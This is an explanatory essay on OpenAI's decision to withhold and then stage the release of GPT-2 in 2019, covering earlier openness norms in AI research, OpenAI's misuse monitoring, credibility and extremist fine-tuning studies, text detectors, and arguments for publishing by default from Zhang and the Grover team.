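# Withholding AI research for safety: GPT-2 in 2019 and the publication norms that followed

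## How AI research was shared before 2019, and why withholding it was unusual

Withholding, in AI research, means deciding not to publish a model, code, data or a finding that its makers could have published. It became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced a text-writing program called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version for fear that people would misuse it. The dispute concerned a publication norm, a shared expectation among researchers about what they should publish, when and to whom. AI researchers in 2019 expected one another to publish nearly everything, quickly and free of charge. They did not always do so, and the exceptions matter for judging how unusual OpenAI's decision was.

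### What an AI publication contains

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which programmers have a computer work out a system's rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. The system, or model, starts as a large collection of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer goes through the examples (sentences, photographs, games of chess) and adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. The resulting numbers are called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its maker's help, and nobody can recall copies once people have downloaded them.

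A laboratory can release some parts of its work and withhold others. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists a runnable system, source code, training data, trained models and a paper as release options, and notes that each can come in fuller or weaker versions.

A paper describes an idea and reports how well it worked. Readers can check the reasoning, dispute the results and, given enough detail, money and skill, build a version from scratch. Source code, the instructions that train and run the model, makes this much easier because papers often leave out small choices that turn out to matter. With the training data, readers can repeat the training instead of approximating it, and can check the examples for mistakes. With the weights, they can skip training, which is the expensive part for a large model, and use the model the same day. A demonstration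 shares the least, because people who visit a website or read a few sample outputs can see what a model does but cannot take it apart or build on it.

Papers evidently leave out much of what others need to replicate their results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. This gap probably overstates the value of their help because, as Pineau and colleagues point out, authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help. Code supplies some of the missing information, even when it is untidy. A later replication study, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), found that poor documentation of code made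 no difference to success as long as the code was shared, whereas poor documentation of data tended to make replication fail.

With enough time and hardware, people can sometimes rebuild an AI system from a detailed paper, without the original code or weights. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and the board game Go by playing against itself, but published neither its source code nor its weights. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), volunteers used the description to build a similar system, Leela Chess Zero, filling the gaps with assumptions. They contributed the code and the computing needed to train it, then put the code and weights in the public domain. Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent also released Go programs. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning,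 lists another version that began as a course project and was scaled down for small computers.

### The custom of openness

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions. After a rejection, researchers may wait several months for the next deadline, and longer if the paper is rejected again. To avoid this delay, they post papers online as preprints before a conference or journal has accepted them, usually on arXiv, a free public repository.

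Sutton and Gong (2017) measured how common posting preprints had become by checking which papers from 63 selective conferences were on arXiv. Across computer science, 23% of the papers published in 2017 were there, up from 1% ten years earlier. In machine learning the share was over 60%. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, authors had posted almost half of the accepted papers before the reviewers reached a decision. Anyone working on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that produced GPT-2, had to follow preprints to keep up. Sutton and Gong mention influential papers that were presented in the same conference session as other researchers' follow-up work.

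Researchers in the field would fight for free access to papers. In 2001 the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a subscription journal, resigned and founded a free one. In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a former executive director of *Machine Learning*, started a petition against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to launch in January 2019. Signatories promised not to submit papers to it, review for it or edit it, and called its adoption by the field "a retrograde step". Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported that the petition went up on a Saturday evening and had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning. By the middle of May it had about 3,000, according to a *Science* article excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).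 The signatories were mostly academics, but the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP also found Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean among them, the heads of AI research at Facebook and Google.

Springer Nature replied that a selective journal costs money to edit and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors, and it went ahead with the launch.

The boycott was over who should pay for papers, and nobody involved proposed keeping a result secret. Springer Nature was itself encouraging authors to post preprints and share their code and data, and the new journal's chief editor, Liesbeth Venema, said in *Launch of Nature Machine Intelligence* that authors were willing to do so. The boycott is good evidence that AI researchers wanted everyone to be able to read their papers, but weak evidence about whether they shared everything else.

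Dietterich told Retraction Watch that the field had embraced openness in software and datasets as well as papers, but software was shared less consistently than that suggests. Gundersen and Kjensmo, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, surveyed 400 papers from two long-running AI conference series and found that only 6% of the algorithms came with code, according to Futurism's *The specter of replication*. Sharing was more common at other conferences, and it was increasing. At NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, fewer than half the accepted papers linked to code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019.

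The NeurIPS organisers had encouraged code sharing with a policy that code was expected, but not required, for accepted papers. The conference's board approved the policy in the winter of 2019, at about the time OpenAI was announcing GPT-2, so OpenAI withheld its model just as the field was asking researchers to share more. In a survey of reviewers, 3,881 responses came from people who had received no code and wished they had. Pineau and colleagues list the objections that the organisers heard most often. Some authors had confidential data, such as medical records, and some, especially in industry, had built on proprietary software. Some experiments needed so much computing that hardly anyone could repeat them, even with the code. Readers who rerun the authors' code may also repeat the authors' mistakes. The list does not mention the risk that someone might use the code to do harm.

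Laboratories were already withholding parts of their work, mostly for ordinary reasons. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project write that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run. Many leave out the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for "practical and commercial reasons". They add that this is not an argument for sharing less. OpenAI was therefore departing from an ideal that the field professed more consistently than it practised.

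### The turn to ethics in 2018 and 2019

In February 2018, a year before GPT-2, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies asked whether the ideal of openness needed changing. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, grew out of a workshop in Oxford the previous year. They described AI as dual use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Software that guides a delivery drone can also guide a weapon, and a program that generates realistic speech can read aloud to the blind or impersonate someone's boss on the telephone. They expected AI to make new attacks possible and existing ones less laborious, for instance by automating the fraudulent emails that criminals then had to tailor to each victim by hand.

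Most of the report is about those threats, and its four main recommendations are general: policymakers should work with technical researchers, researchers should take dual use seriously, the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and more kinds of people should join the discussion. In a list of topics for further study, Brundage and colleagues wrote that the norms of machine learning "strongly point towards openness", which gives attackers new tools along with everyone else. They asked whether it might sometimes be right to delay a finding or not publish it. As far as they could see, researchers who held results back in 2018 were mostly protecting intellectual property, for example to keep a rival from reaching the next result first.

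"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested looking into risk assessments before publication in sensitive areas, services that let customers use a model without seeing its workings, and sharing some results only with a trusted group, but it proposed no rule. It also warned that worries about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for more secrecy than the danger required, for instance when a company's real motive was competition. Anyone who did restrict publication, it said, should give reasons in public so that others could judge them. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, also put their names to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 twelve months later. Some of the people behind the decision to hold the model back, which critics suspected was a marketing trick, had therefore been thinking about the question for some time.

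Meanwhile, many kinds of organisations were publishing principles for ethical AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, mentioned in some form in 73, and 60 mentioned avoiding harm.

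These numbers show that it had become normal for AI organisations to write about ethics. They are less informative about publishing research, because transparency in most of these documents concerned explaining how a system reaches its decisions or telling people how a company uses their data. An organisation could endorse both transparency and the avoidance of harm without deciding what to do with a result that might cause harm if published.

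One document, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), did address that case, and it supported both openness and restriction. According to the university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, drafting began in November 2017 and included 15 workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and others. The university unveiled the declaration on 4 December 2018, ten weeks before GPT-2. The principle of democratic participation includes the sentence "Artificial intelligence research should remain open and accessible to all." Under the principle of prudence, however, the declaration calls it prudent to "restrict open access and public dissemination" of an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety and is very likely to happen.

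Whittlestone and Ovadya describe the two clauses as being in tension, and they are, but the drafters explain in the preface that no principle ranks above another and that each limits the others. On that reading, openness is the general rule and restriction is an exception, allowed only when the harm is serious and misuse is likely. A clause on public authorities has a similar exception. It requires them to let everyone see the code they use to make decisions, unless that code would be seriously dangerous if misused.

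The exception is narrow and hard to use. Before a new kind of model is released, nobody has a record of misuse from which to estimate a probability, and the clause does not specify who should make the estimate. A laboratory worried about fake news would also have to argue that fake news endangers public safety. Both supporters and opponents of releasing GPT-2 could have quoted the declaration in good faith.

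*AI Monthly Digest #6*, a newsletter from the AI firm deepsense.ai covering February 2019, reported that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 "despite best practices and established custom". It noted that ethics and responsibility had been named a major trend of 2019, and added, "The situation where researchers choose safety over progress is unusual." This is only one company's reaction, and the trend came from the firm's own list. That list, *Five top artificial intelligence (AI) trends for 2019*, puts responsibility and transparency last and discusses biased hiring software and who is to blame when a driverless car crashes, but doesn't mention withholding research. The same issue of the newsletter calls releasing code good practice but considers a sufficiently detailed paper without code perfectly acceptable, so the firm was apparently surprised by OpenAI's reason for withholding the model rather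 than by the missing code itself.

Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. The word "major" matters because other researchers had already withheld work. Ovadya and Whittlestone report that the makers of Face2Face, a 2016 program that transfers one person's facial expressions onto another's face in live video, had chosen not to share their code, as had many others working on synthetic video and audio. Those decisions attracted little attention. Google had also recently said that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before releasing it, but that was a general policy. OpenAI named a particular model, told the press that it was too risky to release, and said it hoped to establish a new norm. Within days, other AI researchers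 were accusing it of a publicity stunt.

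## What OpenAI withheld, tested and released with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and released the full model on 5 November, after publishing three smaller versions. During those nine months it watched for misuse, gave outside researchers access to the larger versions and tested how well people and computers could recognise the model's text. It found very little misuse but good evidence that misuse was possible.

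### The February announcement

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a passage. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the model. OpenAI found the pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted and other users had voted up. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

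A user could type a sentence or two and GPT-2 would continue in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it only to predict words, but it could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though much less well than specialised systems. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

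GPT-2 repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on popular topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical ones. Anyone who wanted a convincing article had to generate several and choose the best. OpenAI could steer the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of one kind of text. OpenAI used this method to make GPT-2 write Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating.

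OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. People already did all of these by hand, but OpenAI worried that programs like GPT-2 would make them much cheaper.

OpenAI therefore published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters, about a twelfth as many as the largest. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. Other researchers could read how GPT-2 worked and experiment with a weak version, but they would have to train a strong one themselves.

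OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce and release the model themselves. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit who could release a copy at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged, as critics would later argue, that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so central to AI that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field.

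Many machine-learning researchers complained of hype and damage to academic openness, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. People working on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to start a discussion about publication, even if they did not think GPT-2 itself especially dangerous.

### Four releases in nine months

In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it updated the post with a plan to release the larger versions one by one, which it called staged release. In a staged release, a developer publishes successively stronger versions of a model and leaves time between them to look for harm. OpenAI wanted people to use the intervals to study each version, discuss its effects on society and evaluate what had happened since the last release.

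The fullest account of what OpenAI did in the intervals is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI. A first version came out in August and an expanded one in November. It gives this timeline:

| Month (2019) | Parameters in the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
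| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Expanded report, stronger detector |

OpenAI's early posts listed the same three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The complete training data does not appear anywhere in the timeline.

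When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, it listed the factors it had considered, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each version, how much human help this took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged that this version was riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and that many other groups could already train a model as good. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow.

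When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August, it planned to publish the full model "in a few months". It wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might change this plan, but did not specify how serious either would have to be. Without a stated threshold, outsiders could not check whether the evidence had met one or OpenAI had decided to go ahead regardless.

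### Who might misuse it

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three tiers by skill and resources.

The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money who acted out of ideology or curiosity. Such people can still do damage. In 2016, Twitter users fed offensive phrases to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, until it repeated them and Microsoft took it down. The middle tier consisted of competent programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a program that fills forums with spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a government.

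OpenAI could observe the lower two tiers best, because their members often organise in public. It monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI found only a few explicit plans and no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. It attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement. If that is right, some of the interest in misuse came from the news that OpenAI was worried about it.

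Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, and shared their code. These tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups organise on both sites. Solaiman and colleagues thought that building such tools into a working spam or propaganda operation would be slow, and rated the immediate risk as minimal. They were more worried that someone might put a simple interface on a text generator, which would let people with no technical skill use it. They compared this to the app that had let ordinary users make deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people.

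They knew much less about the top tier, whose members had the most resources and the strongest motives to misuse the model. OpenAI said it could not devote much effort to tracking these groups and left this to governments and specialist companies. The report adds that several governments, which it does not name, had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Monitoring could miss less sophisticated users too. On 26 October 2019, ten days before the full release, a researcher named Max Weiss began using a program to send comments to a US government website that was collecting the public's views on changes to Idaho's Medicaid, the health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. By 30 October the program had submitted 1,001 comments, 55% of the total. Weiss asked 108 people, after some training, to tell a sample of the fakes from other comments, and they classified the fakes correctly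 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. He later withdrew the comments and described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*.

Weiss meant no harm, but somebody else could have done the same and kept quiet about it. Weiss used free code that another programmer had put online to fine-tune the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to release in February. He did not need unusual resources or have to discuss the idea on an extremist forum. A short comment on a narrow subject evidently did not require a large model, so the number of parameters was at best a rough guide to how much harm a version could do.

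### Lending the larger versions to researchers

OpenAI gave four research groups access to versions of GPT-2 it had not released. Some received a copy of the model under a legal agreement, and some used it through a secure interface. A group at Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists might use the model. A University of Oregon group worked on tests for bias, and a University of Texas at Austin group studied whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. The November report includes papers by the Cornell and Middlebury groups as appendices and describes the Oregon and Texas work as still in progress.

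The agreement let partners use the model only for approved research and barred them from passing it on or making money from it. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This was a form of pre-publication review, in which someone with the power to delay or change a work checks it for likely harms.

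The arrangement let outsiders test the full model before its release. It also gave OpenAI a veto, on "safety grounds", over research on its own product, and the published summary of the agreement does not define that term. There is no sign that OpenAI used the veto to hide unfavorable findings. It published Middlebury's unflattering results and repeated them in the announcement of the final release.

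### Do people believe the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, founder of the non-profit Politiwatch, ran the credibility surveys. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and later published the work with OpenAI's Miles Brundage as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020).

In the first study, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue the opening one or two sentences of a *New York Times* article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Each size of the model wrote about 20 stories. To imitate a propagandist with decent English and some time to spare, they kept the few most readable and threw out those with bad grammar, obvious factual mistakes or sudden changes of subject. Participants read either one of these stories or the real article and rated how credible it was. There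 were about 500 participants for each model size.

About 66% of participants found the chosen stories from the 355-million version credible. For the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, the figure was about 75%, statistically similar to the result for the real article. The results varied between groups. OpenAI had reported in August that 72% of one group believed GPT-2's stories and 83% believed the *Times*.

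These percentages are for GPT-2 and a human editor working together, and they rest on very few texts. The *Appendix* (2020) to the published paper shows that participants saw only three stories from the 355-million-parameter version and four from each of the larger ones, all based on the same article. The researchers also surveyed people about each size on a different date, and gave the 355-million version longer openings than the other two. The study is good evidence that GPT-2 could produce a story most readers would accept, but weaker evidence about how much the larger versions improved on the smaller ones, which OpenAI needed to know.

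A follow-up in October came closer to answering that. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, and a short program removed advertisements, newsletter invitations and unfinished last sentences. Nobody selected the best stories. For each version, about 200 people each read a different story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain converted the sum of the ratings to a scale from 1 to 10.

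The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second could have been due to chance. Nineteen readers gave the full model a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774-million version, and Kreps and McCain expected a larger survey to show a real difference between the two. Nobody in the follow-up read a human-written article, so the scores don't show how close any version came to a journalist's writing.

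Many participants noticed that the stories were inconsistent. One pointed out that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another reader of the same version thought the story "seemed very well researched". Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Readers tended to explain away mistakes if the story was plausible overall. This helps explain the small gap between versions, since the larger ones improved more in accuracy than in believability, and readers cared more about believability.

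In another experiment, published a year after the full release, Kreps and colleagues used articles about migrants travelling to the US border and found that reading GPT-2's text did little to change people's views on policy. Kreps and McCain did not find this very reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they argued that propagandists often want to harden existing opinions, or to produce so much noise that people stop listening to the news. GPT-2 could help with either goal without changing anyone's mind.

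In August, OpenAI wrote that Cornell's credibility results made it more cautious about releasing models, but in November it wrote that they made it "more inclined to release" the full one, because the improvement over the 774-million version was so small. Both conclusions are reasonable, since the first was about how convincing the text was and the second was about how much the next release would add. But the 774-million version was available for comparison only because OpenAI had already released it. A developer that judges each version against the last can end up releasing a much more capable model through a series of small increases, none of which looks dangerous.

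### Training GPT-2 on propaganda

Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie asked whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to its own ideology. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and speeches, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each ideology's texts. Each copy then wrote about 50 passages on the greatest danger facing the world.

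They then checked whether the passages matched the source material. The most distinctive words in each set matched the intended ideology, and a program that sorted the passages by topic separated them fairly cleanly. The white supremacist copy sometimes produced several lines arguing against white supremacy, apparently because one of its sources quoted opposing arguments to rebut them. But overall, the copies quickly picked up the vocabulary and positions of their sources.

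This shows that fine-tuning could produce propaganda in bulk. The researchers had not yet tested whether anyone would find it persuasive or mistake it for a real extremist's work, though they were planning a survey on the second question. They argued that quality might not matter much, because extremists who flood the comments under a popular video may need only a large number of posts that are roughly on topic.

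They also ran some of the text through a detector built for Grover, another language model. It flagged far less of the fine-tuned copies' writing than of ordinary GPT-2's, but it hardly ever flagged human writing. The researchers concluded that the detector was still useful, because if it flagged even 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an expert would have reason to suspect a language model. That works only if it flags well under 1% of human writing. The sample was small, and "near-100%" accuracy on human text is too vague to show whether it does.

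### Can software recognise the text?

OpenAI built its own detectors. The simplest classified passages as GPT-2 output or web page text by counting words and pairs of words. Half of the test passages came from each source, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right 88% of the time for the 124-million-parameter version but only 74% for the full model. Larger versions wrote text that was statistically more like a person's.

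Accuracy also depended on how GPT-2 chose its words. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and a user can let it draw from the whole list or only from the most likely words. When OpenAI restricted it to the top 40, the simple detector's accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest version and 93% for the largest. Solaiman and colleagues cite a separate study in which people found this restricted text harder to recognise than other machine-written text. An attacker who chose the setting that best fooled readers would therefore make the text easier for software to detect.

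The stronger detector, which OpenAI released in November, was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text. It identified the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy in passages a few hundred words long, but accuracy fell below about 90% for passages of fewer than 70 words, which would include many social media posts and spam messages. Some detectors trained on text generated with one method of choosing words did no better than chance on text generated with another, although training on a more varied method largely solved this. Detectors trained on large models' writing could recognise small models' writing, but the reverse worked less well. This was a reason to publish samples from the full model early, as OpenAI had done in May, six months before it released the weights.

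A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website checks a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI thought a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and advised websites to use other clues as well, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would let attackers test their text against it and keep whatever got through.

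### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 5 November, as ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues wrote of "minimal evidence of misuse" and concluded that less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought in February.

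OpenAI also gave other reasons for releasing the full model. People were using the smaller versions to correct grammar, complete computer code, write poetry and run games, and would probably find similar uses for the full one. The Cornell follow-up suggested that the final increase in size added little. Withholding the model also offered less and less protection, because OpenAI had already described the method and a determined group could rebuild the model. By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had still kept to its schedule, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

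Some of the evidence weighed against release. Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt the model, and OpenAI's own tests had shown that its text was getting harder to detect. The case for release depended heavily on the lack of observed misuse, but that evidence came mostly from public forums and concerned people who had access only to the smaller versions. OpenAI wrote that it could not be aware of all threats. Even a true absence of misuse could have meant either that the caution had worked or that GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

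Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, discussed the decision again in 2024, after he had left for the AI company Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it to the financial traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. A forecaster can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Willison adds that by then, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost about $20.

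OpenAI published a model card with the weights, a document describing what a model is for and where it fails. In the card, which Vincent quotes in the ethics case study *Open Source AI*, OpenAI did not support uses that "require the generated text to be true", and recommended that nobody put GPT-2 into a system that deals with people without first studying its biases. Anyone who downloaded the model could ignore this advice.

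### OpenAI's recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with three recommendations for researchers who face a similar decision.

OpenAI asked the field to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against the harms, because it had found this difficult to do before each release. It also said that people outside AI research should help to analyse systems that will affect them. OpenAI had begun working on guidance with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profit organisations, but the guidance was not yet finished.

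The report also calls for better arrangements for letting outsiders study a model before its release. OpenAI had negotiated with each partner separately, which took a lot of work and would not scale to dozens of laboratories and models. The report suggests vetting researchers once and then giving them access to many models on the same terms, much as geneticists do with sensitive data. It notes that every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely, and that a private arrangement could leave out the researchers with the most to gain from access, those who cannot afford to train large models themselves.

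The last recommendation was that laboratories should talk to one another before they publish. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but was largely unable to find out how far along other attempts were, since researchers usually keep unfinished work private and it was often unclear whom to ask. It admitted that before the February announcement it had not known whether other laboratories would publish similar systems, or how soon. Withholding GPT-2 could delay misuse by a few weeks at most if a rival was about to release an equivalent model, but might delay it by a year or more if nobody was close.

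## The case for publishing by default

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 even though it was not sure this was right. Its critics thought a laboratory in doubt should publish. In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had "defaulted to locking their model down, rather than defaulting to openness". The EFF found only a bullet-point list of general risks in the announcement, with no rigorous assessment of them.

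Supporters of publishing by default accepted that some knowledge is too dangerous to share, but they put the burden of proof on whoever withholds a result. That person had to show that the danger was specific and that secrecy would reduce it.

### Checking and building on published work

Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford and an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, made the case at length in *OpenAI* (2019), an open appeal to the company published in the magazine. Zhang thanked OpenAI for raising the question of misuse but disagreed with its answer. Zhang argued that AI had advanced so quickly partly because researchers could start from one another's code and models instead of rebuilding them. EFF gave the example of BERT, a language model that Google had released in full less than six months earlier and that other researchers were already using for much new work.

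Publication also lets outsiders check a claim. Zhang expected people to believe OpenAI's results, but only because OpenAI had earned their trust with earlier work they could inspect. "Even if you do not lie, others will," Zhang wrote. A less honest laboratory could give the same safety reasons for publishing a claim that nobody could test.

GPT-2 was hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's best-known sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which seem to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang suspected that an absurd opening made absurd continuations look better than they were. But Zhang's essay also linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and Zhang corrected it after Alec Radford, one of GPT-2's makers, pointed out the mistake. With the weights, Zhang could have generated enough samples to test this suspicion. EFF noted that OpenAI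 had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, and that headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add practical reasons for researchers to want weights. Companies regularly retire the models they offer as a service, and after that nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Safety filters also rule out some legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, which have to include abusive language. However, weights are not enough to trace a model's biases to their origin, because that requires the training data, which the makers of open models often don't release.

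### Zhang's test for suppression

Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs and deepfakes. Knowing that nuclear weapons exist does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict both the materials and the instructions. Zhang thought that even then, refusing to publish would achieve little unless an outside force also stopped other people's research.

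Deceptive technologies lose much of their power once people know about them. Stalin could erase executed rivals from photographs and be believed, because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave schoolchildren the same ability, and society came through "relatively unscathed". Zhang classed GPT-2 as deceptive and concluded that the best protection was to make its abilities as widely known as possible. Open releases do this better than research papers, since artists and hobbyists turn them into things the public sees. Zhang's examples were a website of realistic faces of people who do not exist and an AI-generated portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars.

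Zhang allowed one exception, for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, where a short delay between the paper and the code might stop a quick attacker from exploiting the technology before the public had caught up. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, Zhang wrote, it should commit to a release date, which it had not done.

The test works best when a deceiver needs people to believe something, and is less helpful when sheer volume is enough to deceive or disrupt. The officials who received Max Weiss's machine-written comments on Medicaid could have known all about language models and still been unable to tell which comments to discard. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image is harmed even if every viewer knows it is fake. Zhang's division also assumes that a technology is mainly one kind or the other. That was reasonable for GPT-2, but by 2025 OpenAI was testing whether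 its language models could help people make biological weapons.

### Grover and CTRL

If attackers are going to have text generators, defenders may need them too. For this reason, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a program that writes fake news, so that they could learn to detect it. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover could write a matching article and invent an author. The largest of its three versions, Grover-Mega, had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the full GPT-2. Paid raters gave real propaganda articles rewritten by Grover-Mega a trustworthiness score of 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the human-written originals.

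Grover was also the best detector of its own writing. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, it identified articles correctly 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the next best detector. Accuracy fell below 81% when the version writing the articles was larger than the version checking them, and rose above 98% when the checker was larger. Defenders who had only the small versions would therefore be at a disadvantage against anyone with a large one. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks".

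In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington gave two more reasons to publish. Grover could not yet do much damage, because it wrote long articles imperfectly and a propagandist would have to spend a lot of time directing it. It was also easy to replicate, because collecting the data and training the largest version had cost only about $35,000, and a serious adversary could afford to build something bigger.

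Even so, the team published in stages. In June 2019 it released the code and the weights of the smaller versions. Researchers had to apply for Grover-Mega, and the team checked each applicant before sharing the weights with more than 30 groups. According to the project's notes, *Grover*, the team dropped the application form on 17 September and let anyone download the model. This was seven weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

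Zellers said that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this arrangement, but called it "far from ideal". Checking applicants took time, and the team had made up the rules by itself. Zellers wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage people from releasing an attack without a defence, and suggested that a paper's reviewers might vote on whether to release its model's weights. One of the best-known advocates of openness therefore vetted users for about three months. Unlike OpenAI, however, the team let any research group apply and shared its strongest model from the start.

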